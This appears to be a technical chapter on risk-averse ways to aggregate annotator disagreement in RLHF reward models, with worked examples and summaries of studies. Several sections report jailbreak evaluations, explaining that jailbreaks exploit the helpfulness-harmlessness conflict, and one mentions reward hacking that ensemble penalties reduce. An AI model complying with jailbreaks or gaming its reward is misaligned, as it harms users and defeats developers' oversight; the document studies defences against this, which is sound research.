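In a categorical model, the developer finds the quantile by adding up the probabilities from the lowest score until the total reaches q. The quantile is the score at which they stop. For CVaR, they add up to α instead and average the scores they included, weighting each by its probability and counting only as much of the last one's probability as they need to reach α. A model with ten possible scores has only ten possible quantiles, so responses will often tie. Small errors in the probabilities can also change the quantile. If the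 lowest score has a probability of 1.1%, the 1% quantile is that score, but if the probability is 0.9%, the quantile is at least one step higher.

Quantile regression predicts the quantiles directly and assumes no shape for the distribution. The model has a separate output for each level q. The training loss is q for every point by which the output is too low and 1 − q for every point by which it is too high, so at q = 0.1 an overestimate adds nine times as much loss as an equal underestimate. This loss is smallest when about a tenth of the labels lie below the output. In the ten-annotator table, eight people score the direct answer 9 and two score it 1. At q = 0.1, predicting 1 gives a total loss of 8 × 8 × 0.1 = 6.4 and predicting 9 gives 2 × 8 × 0.9 = 14.4, so the model learns to output 1. At q = 0.3 the losses are 19.2 and 11.2, so it learns to output 9. Averaging the outputs up to level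 α gives an approximate CVaR. The method needs ratings, because comparisons contain no number to fit.

### The rules on the ten-annotator table

| Rule | A: direct answer | B: several views | C: refusal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile | 1 | 3 | 4 | C |
| 30% quantile | 9 | 7 | 4 | A |
| 10% CVaR | 1 | 3 | 4 | C |
| 30% CVaR | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4 | B |
| 50% CVaR | 5.8 | 5.4 | 4 | A |
| 10% quantile, normal fit | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | B |
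| 1% quantile, normal fit | −0.04 | 2.5 | 3.3 | C |

The quantile rule picks the refusal (C) at every level up to 20%, the size of the dissenting minority, and the direct answer (A) at every higher level. It never picks B, because C has the best score in the bottom fifth of the distribution and A has the best score everywhere else. B is second best in both ranges, but the rule can't take that into account because it compares scores at only one quantile.

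CVaR does select the compromise, B, but only over a fairly narrow range of α. Once α passes 20%, A's CVaR is 9 − 1.6/α and B's is 7 − 0.8/α, while C's stays at 4 until α reaches 80%. CVaR therefore picks C when α is below about 27%, B between 27% and 40%, and A above 40%. A developer who had not seen the scores would have no particular reason to choose an α between 27% and 40%.

CVaR also depends on how strongly the dissenters object. If the two dissenters scored A at −100 instead of 1, A's 30% quantile would still be 9, but its 30% CVaR would fall to about −64. However, CVaR, like the mean, requires scores whose differences are meaningful, while a quantile does not.

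These choices assume that the developer takes the top response. A policy trained on the quantile spreads its probability more widely. If the starting policy gives the three responses equal probability, β is 1 and the rewards are the 10% quantiles, the optimal policy gives C a probability of 71%, B 26% and A 4%.

The last two rows of the table use a normal distribution with each response's true mean and standard deviation. At 10%, this changes the choice from C to B, because the normal distribution puts the 10% quantiles of A and B above the two dissenters' scores. At 1%, it puts A's quantile at −0.04, below any score that anyone gave. Under the normal fit, the quantile rule picks C below about 5%, B from there to about 23%, and A above that. The shape the model assumes may therefore make a 10% quantile rule noticeably less or more cautious than the developer expects. The assumed shape matters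 most for very low quantiles, because only about one judgment in a hundred falls below the 1% quantile, and preference datasets usually have a handful of judgments per response.

### The jailbreak experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the quantile rule on jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness, so an answer that complies should rate well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness. If a developer knows which criterion each annotator used, they can train a reward model for each and combine the two explicitly. The quantile rule is meant for cases where nobody recorded the criterion, or where annotators read the same instructions differently.

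They fine-tuned Meta's open model LLaMA-2-7B on the mixed HH-RLHF data described earlier, in which GPT-3.5 had relabeled a random half by the opposite criterion. To test for jailbreaks, they took an existing collection of ChatGPT and Claude answers to jailbreak prompts and kept the 187 prompts where one chatbot had answered safely and the other had complied. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scores the harmful answer higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of pairs in the HH-RLHF helpfulness test set for which it scores the annotators' choice higher.

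| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
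| Categorical, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The quantile rule cut the categorical model's jailbreak rate by more than half and left its helpfulness accuracy unchanged. The model trained only on harmlessness had an even lower jailbreak rate, but its helpfulness accuracy was no better than chance, so the quantile rule is more useful than discarding the helpfulness labels.

Part of the improvement only offsets a loss, because both distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard model did when ranked by their means. For a developer deciding whether to switch, the fairer comparison is with the standard model, which preferred the harmful answer in 47 of 187 pairs (25.1%). With the low quantile, the categorical model did so in 25 pairs and the mean-and-variance model in 38. The difference of 22 is probably real, but the difference of nine could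 easily be chance.

In the mean-and-variance version, the 1% quantile ranks the safe answer first whenever the harmful answer's lead in the mean is less than 2.33 times its excess standard deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues plot an example in which the harmful answer has both the higher mean and the higher standard deviation, and its lower quantile falls below that of the safe answer. In a normal model, the quantile level mainly sets how heavily σ counts. The 1% level looks extreme because about half the labels follow each criterion, and in a clean mixture of that kind any quantile below 50% would fall among the harmlessness judgments. The paper reports results only for the 1% level, so we can't tell how much the outcome depends on it.

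Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy. They tested which of two existing answers a reward model scores higher, whereas a policy in training generates new answers and drifts toward any whose spread of judgments the reward model has underestimated. They also didn't measure over-refusal. They measured helpfulness accuracy on pairs of answers to mostly harmless requests, and a reward model could order such pairs well while scoring a needless refusal above both answers. Finally, they created disagreement by mixing two criteria in equal shares, and a small group of people who object to an answer would be harder to detect. GPT-3.5's labels also add noise, since they matched the original human labels only 63% of the time when it used the same criterion as the humans.

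### A population of reward functions

A distribution for each response doesn't record which low scores come from the same person. Suppose a conversation has two turns, and each turn has one annotator who dislikes it. The predicted distributions don't depend on whether it is the same annotator both times, but if it is, one person is badly served throughout. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by learning a set of complete reward functions, each meant to represent one consistent point of view.

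The algorithm begins with a large pool of random candidates. To select one, it shuffles the comparisons, discards every candidate that gets the first comparison wrong, then does the same with the second, and continues until one candidate is left. It skips any comparison that every remaining candidate would fail. When two comparisons conflict, the one that comes first in the shuffle takes priority, so a different shuffle can favor the other. This method, called lexicase selection, tends to find Pareto-optimal candidates, meaning that no rival does at least as well on every comparison and better on some. After filling a new pool this way, the algorithm adds random noise to the candidates and repeats the process.

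Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues first ran this on the synthetic problem described earlier, where a hidden coin flip doubles or zeroes the value of every number from 0.8 up. With a few labels from each group, they could pick a fitting reward function for each. A Bayesian method called B-REx, which samples reward functions plausible under the Bradley-Terry model, fitted only one of the two groups.

They then repeated the jailbreak test, running 100 rounds of selection on the last layer of Siththaranjan and colleagues' standard model and keeping 100 reward functions. Scoring each response by its average across the 100 functions gave a jailbreak rate of 17.6% and a helpfulness accuracy of 66.1%. Scoring it by the 10th percentile gave 15.0% and 65.7%. The categorical model with its 1% quantile is still slightly ahead on jailbreaks, by what must be three prompts out of 187, so the two methods are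 practically level. Most of the improvement over the standard model came from the population, since using the average lowered the jailbreak rate by 7.5 points and using the 10th percentile instead lowered it by only another 2.6.

B-REx did much worse. Its jailbreak rate was 28.3% using the average and 27.8% using the 10th percentile, and switching to the percentile reduced helpfulness accuracy from 67.5% to 50.4%, about chance. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues attribute the poor result to the Bradley-Terry likelihood, which handles conflicting preferences badly. Much of the result is probably explained by the difference between disagreement and estimation uncertainty. B-REx assumes a single shared reward and samples estimates of it, so the spread of the sample mostly reflects uncertainty about that reward. A low percentile therefore penalizes responses whose estimated reward is uncertain, and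 these need not be the responses people disagree about.

Taking a percentile across reward functions also requires their scores to be comparable. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues subtract each function's median score on the training data, which removes arbitrary shifts but not differences in scale. A function with an unusually large scale can therefore still dominate the lowest scores.

### Policies trained on the lower tail

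The tests above only rank fixed responses. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, also trained a policy. His reward model uses a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 network and predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 rated attributes such as helpfulness, honesty and code readability. A second network sets each attribute's weight based on the prompt. At each quantile level, the combined quantile is the weighted sum of the attributes' quantiles.

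That last step loses some disagreement. Suppose everyone rates a response 9 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the two attributes have equal weight. The weighted sum is 5 at every quantile level, with no spread, whereas pooling the two sets of ratings would leave half of them at 1. Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution, but it resembles the ratings of one judge who averages the attributes. It would mostly lose the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that the jailbreak experiment relied on.

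On RewardBench the model scored 91.2%, compared with 90.8% for ArmoRM, which has a similar design but predicts single scores, and 83.6% for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied the frozen network. The benchmark compares point scores, so these results are little evidence of how well the model predicts the tails.

For the policy experiment, Dorka trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 policies on HH-RLHF prompts. One policy's reward was the mean of the predicted distribution. The other's was

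−E[e^(−λ × score)]

which ranks single responses in the same order as the entropic value with risk parameter λ. Although his reward model predicts quantiles, Dorka did not use a low quantile as the training reward. By the end of training, the risk-averse policy had higher predicted quantiles from 5% to 25%, and the two policies had similar mean rewards. Dorka presents these results as curves, and the scores come from the same reward model that trained both policies. They show that training can raise a predicted lower tail without much loss in the predicted mean. Whether people would find fewer terrible answers is another matter, and testing it would take human raters or at least an independent reward model.

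Researchers have tested CVaR more fully, mostly outside language models. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) addresses the estimation uncertainty that arises when some behaviors appear in far fewer comparisons than others. For each recorded behavior, its method, UA-PbRL, estimates a beta distribution for the chance of beating an average rival. The distribution's two parameters work like counts of wins and losses, and it narrows as the counts grow. UA-PbRL uses this distribution as a prior when it fits a reward model with a mean and a standard deviation for each step. It then learns the distribution of total future reward and trains a policy to maximize the CVaR of that distribution.

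Two simulated robot tasks provide the clearest test, because Xu and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical version that maximizes the mean. Each task has a shortcut through a region where random noise disturbs the robot. The figures are averages over four training runs, with 100 test episodes per run.

| Task and objective | Mean reward | Mean of worst 10% of episodes | Steps in the risky region |
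|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, maximizing the mean | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 |
| Ant, maximizing CVaR | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |
| Swimmer, maximizing the mean | −2,575 | −4,070 | 231 |
| Swimmer, maximizing CVaR | −2,913 | −3,498 | 114 |

As one would expect from the rule, CVaR improved the worst episodes, by 420 points on one task and 572 on the other, but lowered the mean by 128 and 338. The gain in the worst episodes on the ant task is about four times the spread between runs, while the other three differences are only about twice the spread. The researchers built the tasks so that the risky behaviors were also the rarely compared ones, which is the situation their method is designed for.

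They also fine-tuned two language models, with 1.1 and 8 billion parameters, on human safety preferences, and had GPT-4o judge the answers to 280 prompts from 14 categories of harm. They report that UA-PbRL reduced harmful output, but they show its win rates against ordinary RLHF and distributional preference learning only in a plot, without exact percentages. They attribute the reduction to harmful sentences being rare in the training data and therefore uncertain. Some excellent answers are rare too, and a rule that avoids unfamiliar responses will also avoid those. This caution fades as data accumulate, so it gives dissenters no lasting protection.

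More recently, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, applied tail rules to the harmfulness of a policy's output. They build on Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to assign each response a cost for harmfulness, then maximizes helpfulness while holding the average cost below a limit. Their method compares the new policy's costs with those of the starting policy, quantile by quantile, and requires that

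∫₀¹ w(q) × max(Q_start(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

where κ is the required improvement and the weights w(q) decide which quantiles count. Equal weights target the average cost. Weight on the top quantiles alone targets CVaR, since for costs the bad tail is the upper one, and all the weight at one level targets a single quantile. Ideally the new policy has lower costs at every quantile, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. The constraint doesn't guarantee this, because it counts improvements and ignores quantiles where costs have risen.

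They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, three times with each set of weights. They used the cost model from training to classify responses as safe or unsafe. They also used GPT-4o-mini to compare answers to prompts from HarmBench, an adversarial set not used in training.

| Policy | Safe responses (± spread over runs) | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
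|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 55% | 12% | 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| Equal weights | 92% ± 5 | 38% | 40% |
| Single quantile | 88% ± 10 | 40% | 32% |
| CVaR | 97% ± 0 | 29% | 25% |
| Exponential weights | 96% ± 1 | 28% | 20% |

CVaR gave the highest share of safe responses and the single quantile the lowest of the trained policies, with a large spread between runs. The single-quantile version did not clearly reduce even the quantile it targeted. This fits the weakness in the ten-annotator table, where a rule based on one point ignores the values on either side of it. The CVaR version had a slightly higher average cost than Safe RLHF, so its improvement was confined to the tail. On HarmBench, the margins over Safe RLHF are mostly no larger than the variation between runs. The CVaR and single-quantile policies scored lower than Safe RLHF on the helpfulness model, while the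 policy with exponential weights, which favor high costs but still count all the others, scored about the same. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that losing some helpfulness may be acceptable in medical or legal uses.

This method uses a distribution over the policy's responses. A Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single harm score, which averages away any disagreement about how harmful the response is. If the same method were applied to the mean scores in the ten-annotator table, a policy that always gave the direct answer to prompts like this one would have no bad tail, because every response would score 7.4, even though the same two people would rate each one 1.

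## Subtracting a penalty for disagreement

Quantile rules and CVaR judge a response by the bottom of its distribution. A developer can also start from the mean and subtract something for spread, so that every annotator's score still affects the result. There are three common ways to do this:

mean minus k standard deviations = μ − kσ

mean minus λ times the variance = μ − λσ²

entropic value = −(1/θ) log E[e^(−θ × score)]

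The developer chooses k, λ or θ, and higher values mean more caution. As the value approaches zero, each rule approaches the mean. If the scores follow a normal distribution, μ − kσ is a quantile, and the entropic value equals the variance penalty with λ = θ/2. These equivalences no longer hold for other distributions, such as the one in the ten-annotator table.

| Rule | Picks A: direct answer | Picks B: several views | Picks C: refusal |
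|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus k standard deviations | k below 0.75 | k from 0.75 to 1.67 | k above 1.67 |
| Mean minus λ times the variance | λ below 0.16 | λ from 0.16 to 0.83 | λ above 0.83 |
| Entropic value | θ below 0.23 | θ from 0.23 to 1.43 | θ above 1.43 |

All three rules pick the compromise, B, for a fairly wide middle range of settings, whereas a quantile never picks it and CVaR does so only for a narrow range. The ranges for λ and θ depend on the scale of the scores, so they apply only to this table.

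### The entropic value as a worst case

The entropic formula has a natural interpretation in terms of an adversary who changes how much each annotator's score counts in order to make a response look as bad as possible. Under CVaR, the adversary can raise any weight up to a fixed cap without penalty, whereas under the entropic value, the adversary can choose any weights but incurs a penalty for departing from the original ones.

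Write pᵢ for annotator i's original weight (one tenth each, in the table), sᵢ for their score and qᵢ for the weight the adversary gives them. The price is the KL divergence between the two sets of weights, divided by θ, so the adversary looks for the weights that minimize

Σ qᵢsᵢ + (1/θ) Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

To find the minimum, define a set of tilted weights that favor low scores:

tᵢ = pᵢ e^(−θsᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σ pⱼ e^(−θsⱼ)

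Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives sᵢ = −(1/θ) [log(tᵢ/pᵢ) + log Z]. Putting this into the adversary's total turns it into

(1/θ) Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/tᵢ) − (1/θ) log Z

The sum is the KL divergence between q and t, which is never negative and is zero only when q = t. The adversary therefore chooses the tilted weights, which leaves −(1/θ) log Z, the entropic value.

In the ten-annotator table with θ = 1, the adversary does the following.

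| Response | Weight moved to the two dissenters | Average under those weights | Price paid | Entropic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: direct answer | 99.9% | 1.01 | 1.60 | 2.61 |
| B: several views | 93.2% | 3.27 | 1.27 | 4.54 |
| C: refusal | 8.4% | 4.08 | 0.05 | 4.14 |

For the refusal, the adversary shifts weight away from the dissenters because they score it higher. B ranks above A because its lowest scores are higher than A's, and the adversary still incurs a penalty for concentrating weight on B's lowest scores.

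Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, use this derivation to connect several older rules. When θ is close to zero, any change of weights costs too much, so the adversary leaves them alone and the value is the mean. When θ is very large, reweighting is almost free and the value approaches the lowest score. In between, the formula expands into

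μ − (θ/2)σ² + (θ²/6)κ₃ − …

where κ₃ is the third central moment, which is negative when a few scores lie far below the rest. Dropping everything after the second term leaves the variance penalty. For a normal distribution the later terms are all zero, so nothing is lost.

For other shapes, the approximation holds only if θ is small compared with the spread. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten reward models, eight of which give a response a high score and two of which flag it, the same split as for A. As θ grows, the variance-penalized score falls below the lowest score that any of the ten gave. In the ten-annotator table, this happens to A once λ passes 0.625. At λ = 1, A's penalized score is −2.84, although no annotator scored it below 1. The matching entropic value, with θ = 2, is 1.80.

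The size of the objecting group also affects the entropic value. If a share p of annotators give the lowest score, the value can exceed that score by at most log(1/p)/θ, however much everyone else likes the response. For A with θ = 1 the limit is 1 + log 5 = 2.61, which A has already reached. If only one annotator in a hundred objected, the limit would be 5.6. (Applied to how well off people are, the same formula measures inequality.)

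The adversary is an assumption, though. Hahami and colleagues also derive the opposite rule, in which spread raises a response's value, by treating e^(reward) as proportional to the chance that a response is the right one and averaging over the possible rewards. At the same setting, A would score 8.78. So probability theory alone gives no reason for caution here. There are two quite different reasons it could be justified, either that high scores may be mistaken or that low scores deserve extra weight.

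### Losing to a response that everyone likes less

A serious fault of variance penalties is that they can favor a response that every annotator considers worse. Suppose half the annotators score one response 6 and the other half score it 10, while everyone scores a second response 5. Every annotator prefers the first response. Its mean is 8 and its variance is 4, so with λ = 1 its penalized score is 8 − 4 = 4, which is lower than the second response's 5.

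This happens because scores above the mean add to the variance just as scores below it do. If an annotator's score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, raising it further lowers the penalized total. The standard-deviation rule has the same fault for anyone more than 1/k standard deviations above the mean. If nine annotators score a response 5 and the tenth scores it 10, the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. With k = 0.5 the response gets 4.75, so it ranks below a response that all ten score 5, even though no annotator scored it lower.

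A small enough penalty avoids the problem. On a scale from 1 to 10, no score can be more than 9 above the mean, so for any λ up to 1/18, or about 0.056, raising an annotator's score never lowers the option's overall value. But in the ten-annotator table, the rule keeps choosing A until λ reaches 0.16, so a penalty that small would be too weak to protect the two dissenters.

Quantiles, CVaR and the entropic value don't have this fault. If everyone scores response A at least as high as response B, then each person's e^(−θ × score) is no larger for A than for B. The average is therefore no larger either, so A's entropic value is at least as high as B's. With θ = 2, which corresponds to λ = 1, the 6-or-10 response has an entropic value of 6.35. A quantile can't fall when scores rise, because raising scores can't increase the share of them at or below any given point.

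This protection depends on the reward model representing the scores accurately. A mean-and-variance model would describe the 6-or-10 response as a normal distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. Its 1% quantile is then 3.35 and its entropic value with θ = 2 is 4, so both rules again prefer the response that everyone likes less. Switching from a variance penalty to an entropic value makes no difference in such a model. The developer also needs a categorical or quantile model, or the individual ratings.

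### Penalties on the spread between criteria

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, trained policies with both the variance penalty and the entropic value, so the two can be compared directly. They penalize spread between criteria rather than between people. They worry that averaging lets beautiful writing make up for missing information in a medical answer.

Each training prompt comes with a rubric of 5 to 17 criteria. The policy writes 16 answers to the prompt, and GPT-4o-mini marks whether each answer meets each criterion. To put the criteria on one scale, the method takes each criterion in turn, subtracts the average mark across the 16 answers from each mark, and divides by the standard deviation. It then combines each answer's standardized marks with the entropic formula. The risk parameter rises from 0.5 to 2 during training, so an answer's lowest standardized marks gradually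 get more weight.

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on medical prompts, five times for each method, and tested them on the 5,000 questions of HealthBench, a health benchmark graded by rubric. They saved each model six times during training. The table shows average scores for the best and the last of those six versions.

| How the criteria are combined | 3B: best | 3B: last | 7B: best | 7B: last | 14B: best | 14B: last |
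|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | 0.172 | 0.023 | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| Entropic value | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| Minimum | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| One overall grade from the judge | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |

The entropic value did well throughout, and its main advantage is that the policy deteriorated less late in training. The best versions are closer together, and at 14B the entropic value leads a single overall grade by 0.012, less than its own standard deviation of 0.017 between runs. The variance penalty matched it at 7B but collapsed at 3B. The collapse could come from the fault described above. With λ = 1, once a criterion's score is more than half a point above the answer's own average, a small gap on a standardized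 scale, raising it further counts against the answer. The researchers don't test this explanation. They also chose their settings from single 7B runs scored on HealthBench itself, which probably inflates their method's results somewhat at that size.

In single runs with 7B-parameter models, the gains over the mean were in accuracy, completeness and awareness of context, while communication and instruction following got somewhat worse. On a separate task, calling software tools in a required format, the model trained with the entropic rule learned the format sooner, but final accuracy was about the same for every method.

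Any rule that favors low scores can give extra weight to noise, because random marks are often the lowest and the rule has no way to separate them from meaningful ones. Montero and colleagues flipped one criterion's marks at random half the time, which made the criterion worthless. The minimum gave it 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, and the entropic rule gave it 1.2 times. The corruption had no detectable effect on the HealthBench scores, at least in these 3B models.

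Standardizing the marks also cancels the priorities in the rubric, so an optional criterion counts as much as an essential one unless the developer applies the weights afterwards. Standardizing people's scores would likewise remove any sign that one person has more at stake. In the ten-annotator table, standardizing each person's three scores switches the minimum rule's choice from the refusal to B, because the eight annotators' dislike of the refusal now counts as much as the two dissenters' dislike of A.

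### Reranking candidate answers

A penalty can also be applied when a chatbot answers, without retraining it. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) has the chatbot write several candidate answers to each prompt, 16 in the automated tests, and then uses a rule to pick one.

The method has three variants. The plain one picks the candidate with the highest entropic value, using θ = 1. DARC-τ first discards candidates whose risk premium, the gap between the mean and the entropic value, exceeds a limit τ. It then picks the remaining candidate with the highest entropic value, or the highest mean in the version in the paper's appendix. DARC-ε picks the candidate with the smallest standard deviation among those whose entropic value is within ε of the highest.

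In the ten-annotator table, the risk premiums are 4.8 for A, 1.7 for B and 0.1 for C. The plain rule picks B, and so does DARC-τ with a limit of 2. DARC-ε picks B with ε = 0.25, the setting Zou and colleagues use, but picks C, the refusal, with ε = 0.5, because C is only 0.4 behind B and has less spread. DARC-ε also has a mild form of the earlier fault. The response that nine people score 5 and one scores 10 has an entropic value of 5.10, but with ε = 0.25 the rule ranks it below one that everybody scores 5.

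Developers seldom have several human ratings of every candidate, so Zou and colleagues use a language model to rephrase each one, keeping the facts and the approximate length. They score the original and the rewrites with a reward model called Skywork, and use the spread of the scores as a proxy for human disagreement. They report that using eight rewrites per candidate adds about 2% to response time. That figure appears to cover only the scoring, since eight rewrites of each of 16 candidates would be far more text than the candidates themselves.

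In the human evaluation, five people rated each response from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had chosen it. The breakdown by disagreement covers 500 prompts. The baseline picks the response with the highest mean reward. Two of the competing methods penalize something other than disagreement. Caution penalizes responses that look unusual, and MC-Dropout penalizes responses whose scores change when parts of the reward model are randomly switched off.

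| Selection rule | Mean rating | Standard deviation between raters | Mean rating on the worst tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean reward | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| MC-Dropout | 7.73 | 0.64 | 7.19 |
| Caution | 7.82 | 0.61 | 7.15 |
| DARC, plain | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| DARC-τ | 7.83 | 0.58 | 7.46 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |

DARC-ε had the highest mean, the least disagreement and the best results on difficult prompts. Zou and colleagues also divided the prompts into fifths by how much the raters disagreed about the baseline's answer.

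| Disagreement about the baseline's answer | Average gain from DARC-ε | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.13 | 11 | 80 | 9 |
| Second fifth | 0.24 | 17 | 71 | 12 |
| Middle fifth | 0.45 | 34 | 55 | 11 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.76 | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| Highest fifth | 1.04 | 51 | 45 | 4 |

The rule changes little where people agree and helps most where they disagree, as a developer would hope, but some of the slope may be an artifact. Ratings that average near 8 on a scale that stops at 10 can spread widely only if some of them are low. Some low ratings occur by chance, so prompts in the highest fifth would tend to have unluckily low baseline ratings, and almost any other answer would look like an improvement. Comparing the baseline with a randomly chosen candidate would measure this effect.

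The paper also gives conflicting figures for DARC-ε's average gain. In a check on whether the results depend on how the ratings are scored, the gain is 0.13, with 259 wins, 166 ties and 75 losses. The two tables above imply a gain of 0.52, with 155 wins, 301 ties and 44 losses. Zou and colleagues don't explain the difference. Both sets of figures favor DARC-ε, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

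These results are weaker evidence about minorities than they might seem. The figure for the worst tenth of prompts is calculated from the average of the five raters' ratings, so it can't show whether one rater was badly served. A panel of five will also include no one from a 20% minority about a third of the time.

### Whether the spread measures human disagreement

The method's spread comes from rewrites, so Zou and colleagues checked this proxy against the spread of human ratings for the same answers. The rank correlation was 0.65. It fell to 0.41 after they controlled for mean reward and answer length, so part of the match comes from both kinds of spread varying with those two things. Of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, the proxy placed 64 in its own top 100, compared with 20 expected by chance. The researchers recommend using the proxy to find prompts to show to people,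 and it is good enough for that. They call it a screening signal and don't claim that it estimates how much people disagree.

The proxy can overestimate or underestimate human disagreement. One prompt is the riddle that asks what position you are in after you overtake the runner in second place. All the raters gave the correct answer the same score, but the reward model's scores for reworded versions of it had a standard deviation of 3.2. Another prompt asks for a probability, and the answer stops just before the final figure. The human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.6, while the proxy's was zero. Every rewrite was presumably cut off at the same place, which would explain why the reward model's score didn't change.

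The second failure suggests a deeper limit, which is that rewriting an answer keeps its meaning, and many disagreements are about the meaning. Eight rewordings of the direct answer in the ten-annotator table would all be direct answers, which the same eight people would like and the same two would dislike. A reward model that had learned the average would score each of them at about 7.4, with hardly any spread. The proxy may therefore miss the kind of conflict that a rule for protecting minorities is meant to handle. Zou and colleagues also tried rewrites that strip out flattery, padding and rigid formatting. Combining both kinds raised the correlation slightly, to 0.67, but the added rewrites also leave an answer's position unchanged.

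### Why the average rating rose

A penalty for disagreement should lower the average score. In the ten-annotator table, moving from A to B lowers the mean by 1.2 points. In the automated tests, DARC-ε lowered the average reward slightly, for example from 4.53 to 4.46 for Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark. But the human raters liked its choices better on average than the baseline's.

The rule was most likely correcting the reward model's mistakes. The highest of 16 imperfect scores is more likely than the others to be too high, because a candidate can score highest by being good or by being overrated. If a score drops when someone rewords the answer, it probably depended partly on the original wording. Penalizing that instability removes overrated candidates, so even a developer who cared only about the mean rating would want to do it.

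The other methods' results fit this explanation. Caution does not try to measure disagreement between people, yet it raised the mean rating by 0.26, almost as much as plain DARC, at 0.28. DARC-ε did better than either. The paper's comparison of rewriting methods repeats the human ratings for DARC-ε, unchanged, as the results for ordinary rewrites. This implies that even in the human evaluation, the rule was penalizing the reward model's sensitivity to wording and had no access to the raters' disagreement.

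Some of the disagreement was also about plain defects, which a better answer can remove without lowering anyone's rating. When asked for the third verse of a pop song that has no third verse, the baseline gave a rambling reply full of lyrics that got ratings of 3, 5, 6, 3 and 6. DARC-ε chose a short answer that said there was no such verse, which got 8, 8, 7, 8 and 7.

Another of the paper's examples is closer to a conflict of values. The prompt is a question about whether the ATF, the US agency that enforces federal gun laws, violates the American people's rights. The baseline's answer argues that the agency is unconstitutional, and the five raters gave it 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. The answer that DARC-ε chose describes the agency's legal basis and mentions the debate. The raters gave it 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7, raising the mean from 5.0 to 7.2 (the paper prints 7.6). One rater's score fell from 9 to 7,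 while another's rose from 1 to 8. The rule is supposed to make this kind of trade, but a few chosen examples can't show how often it does.

### One penalty or two

Researchers in this field first used penalties on spread to guard against errors in reward models. Hahami and colleagues trace these penalties to Coste and colleagues, who in 2024 trained several reward models on the same task and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The minimum and the variance penalty both reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions the same year but warned that the models in an ensemble can make the same mistakes, so that their scores agree and the penalty disappears. They also found that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

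The spread in such an ensemble is estimation uncertainty, but the formula is the same as for disagreement, so it is easy to apply one penalty to both. Hahami and colleagues' derivation accepts any distribution of rewards, and they mention ensembles alongside Dorka's quantile model, whose spread comes at least partly from differences between ratings. By default, they propose setting the penalty's θ to 1 divided by the weight of the KL penalty that limits the policy's drift during training. This saves tuning a second number, but they acknowledge that θ and the KL weight play different roles. The limit on drift has no obvious connection with how much weight a dissenting minority should get.

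A derivation by Zou and colleagues shows how differently penalties for the two kinds of spread should behave. They justify subtracting the standard-deviation penalty because it gives a lower confidence bound, an estimate of the mean that is unlikely to be too high given only n ratings. The penalty weight k therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose k is 1 with ten annotators, so that the rule picks B in the table. With a thousand annotators whose scores split in the same way, k would be 0.1 and the rule would pick A. This is correct if the penalty is meant to guard against an unlucky choice of annotators, because the mean is now known quite accurately. But it fails to protect the 200 dissenters who still score A at 1.

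(The full bound is also too loose to guarantee anything at the sample sizes in the paper. With five candidates, five ratings each on a ten-point scale and 95% confidence, one of its terms alone subtracts about 31 points. The term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change their ranking, and Zou and colleagues use the bound only to motivate the shape of the penalty.)

There is a reasonable case for a single penalty. A developer who wants to protect the next user from a bad answer may not care why the answer might be bad, and in practice the two kinds of spread are hard to separate. But a single penalty has to use one rate for both. An ensemble of distributional reward models allows two, because its total variance splits exactly:

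total variance = average of the models' predicted variances + variance of the models' predicted means

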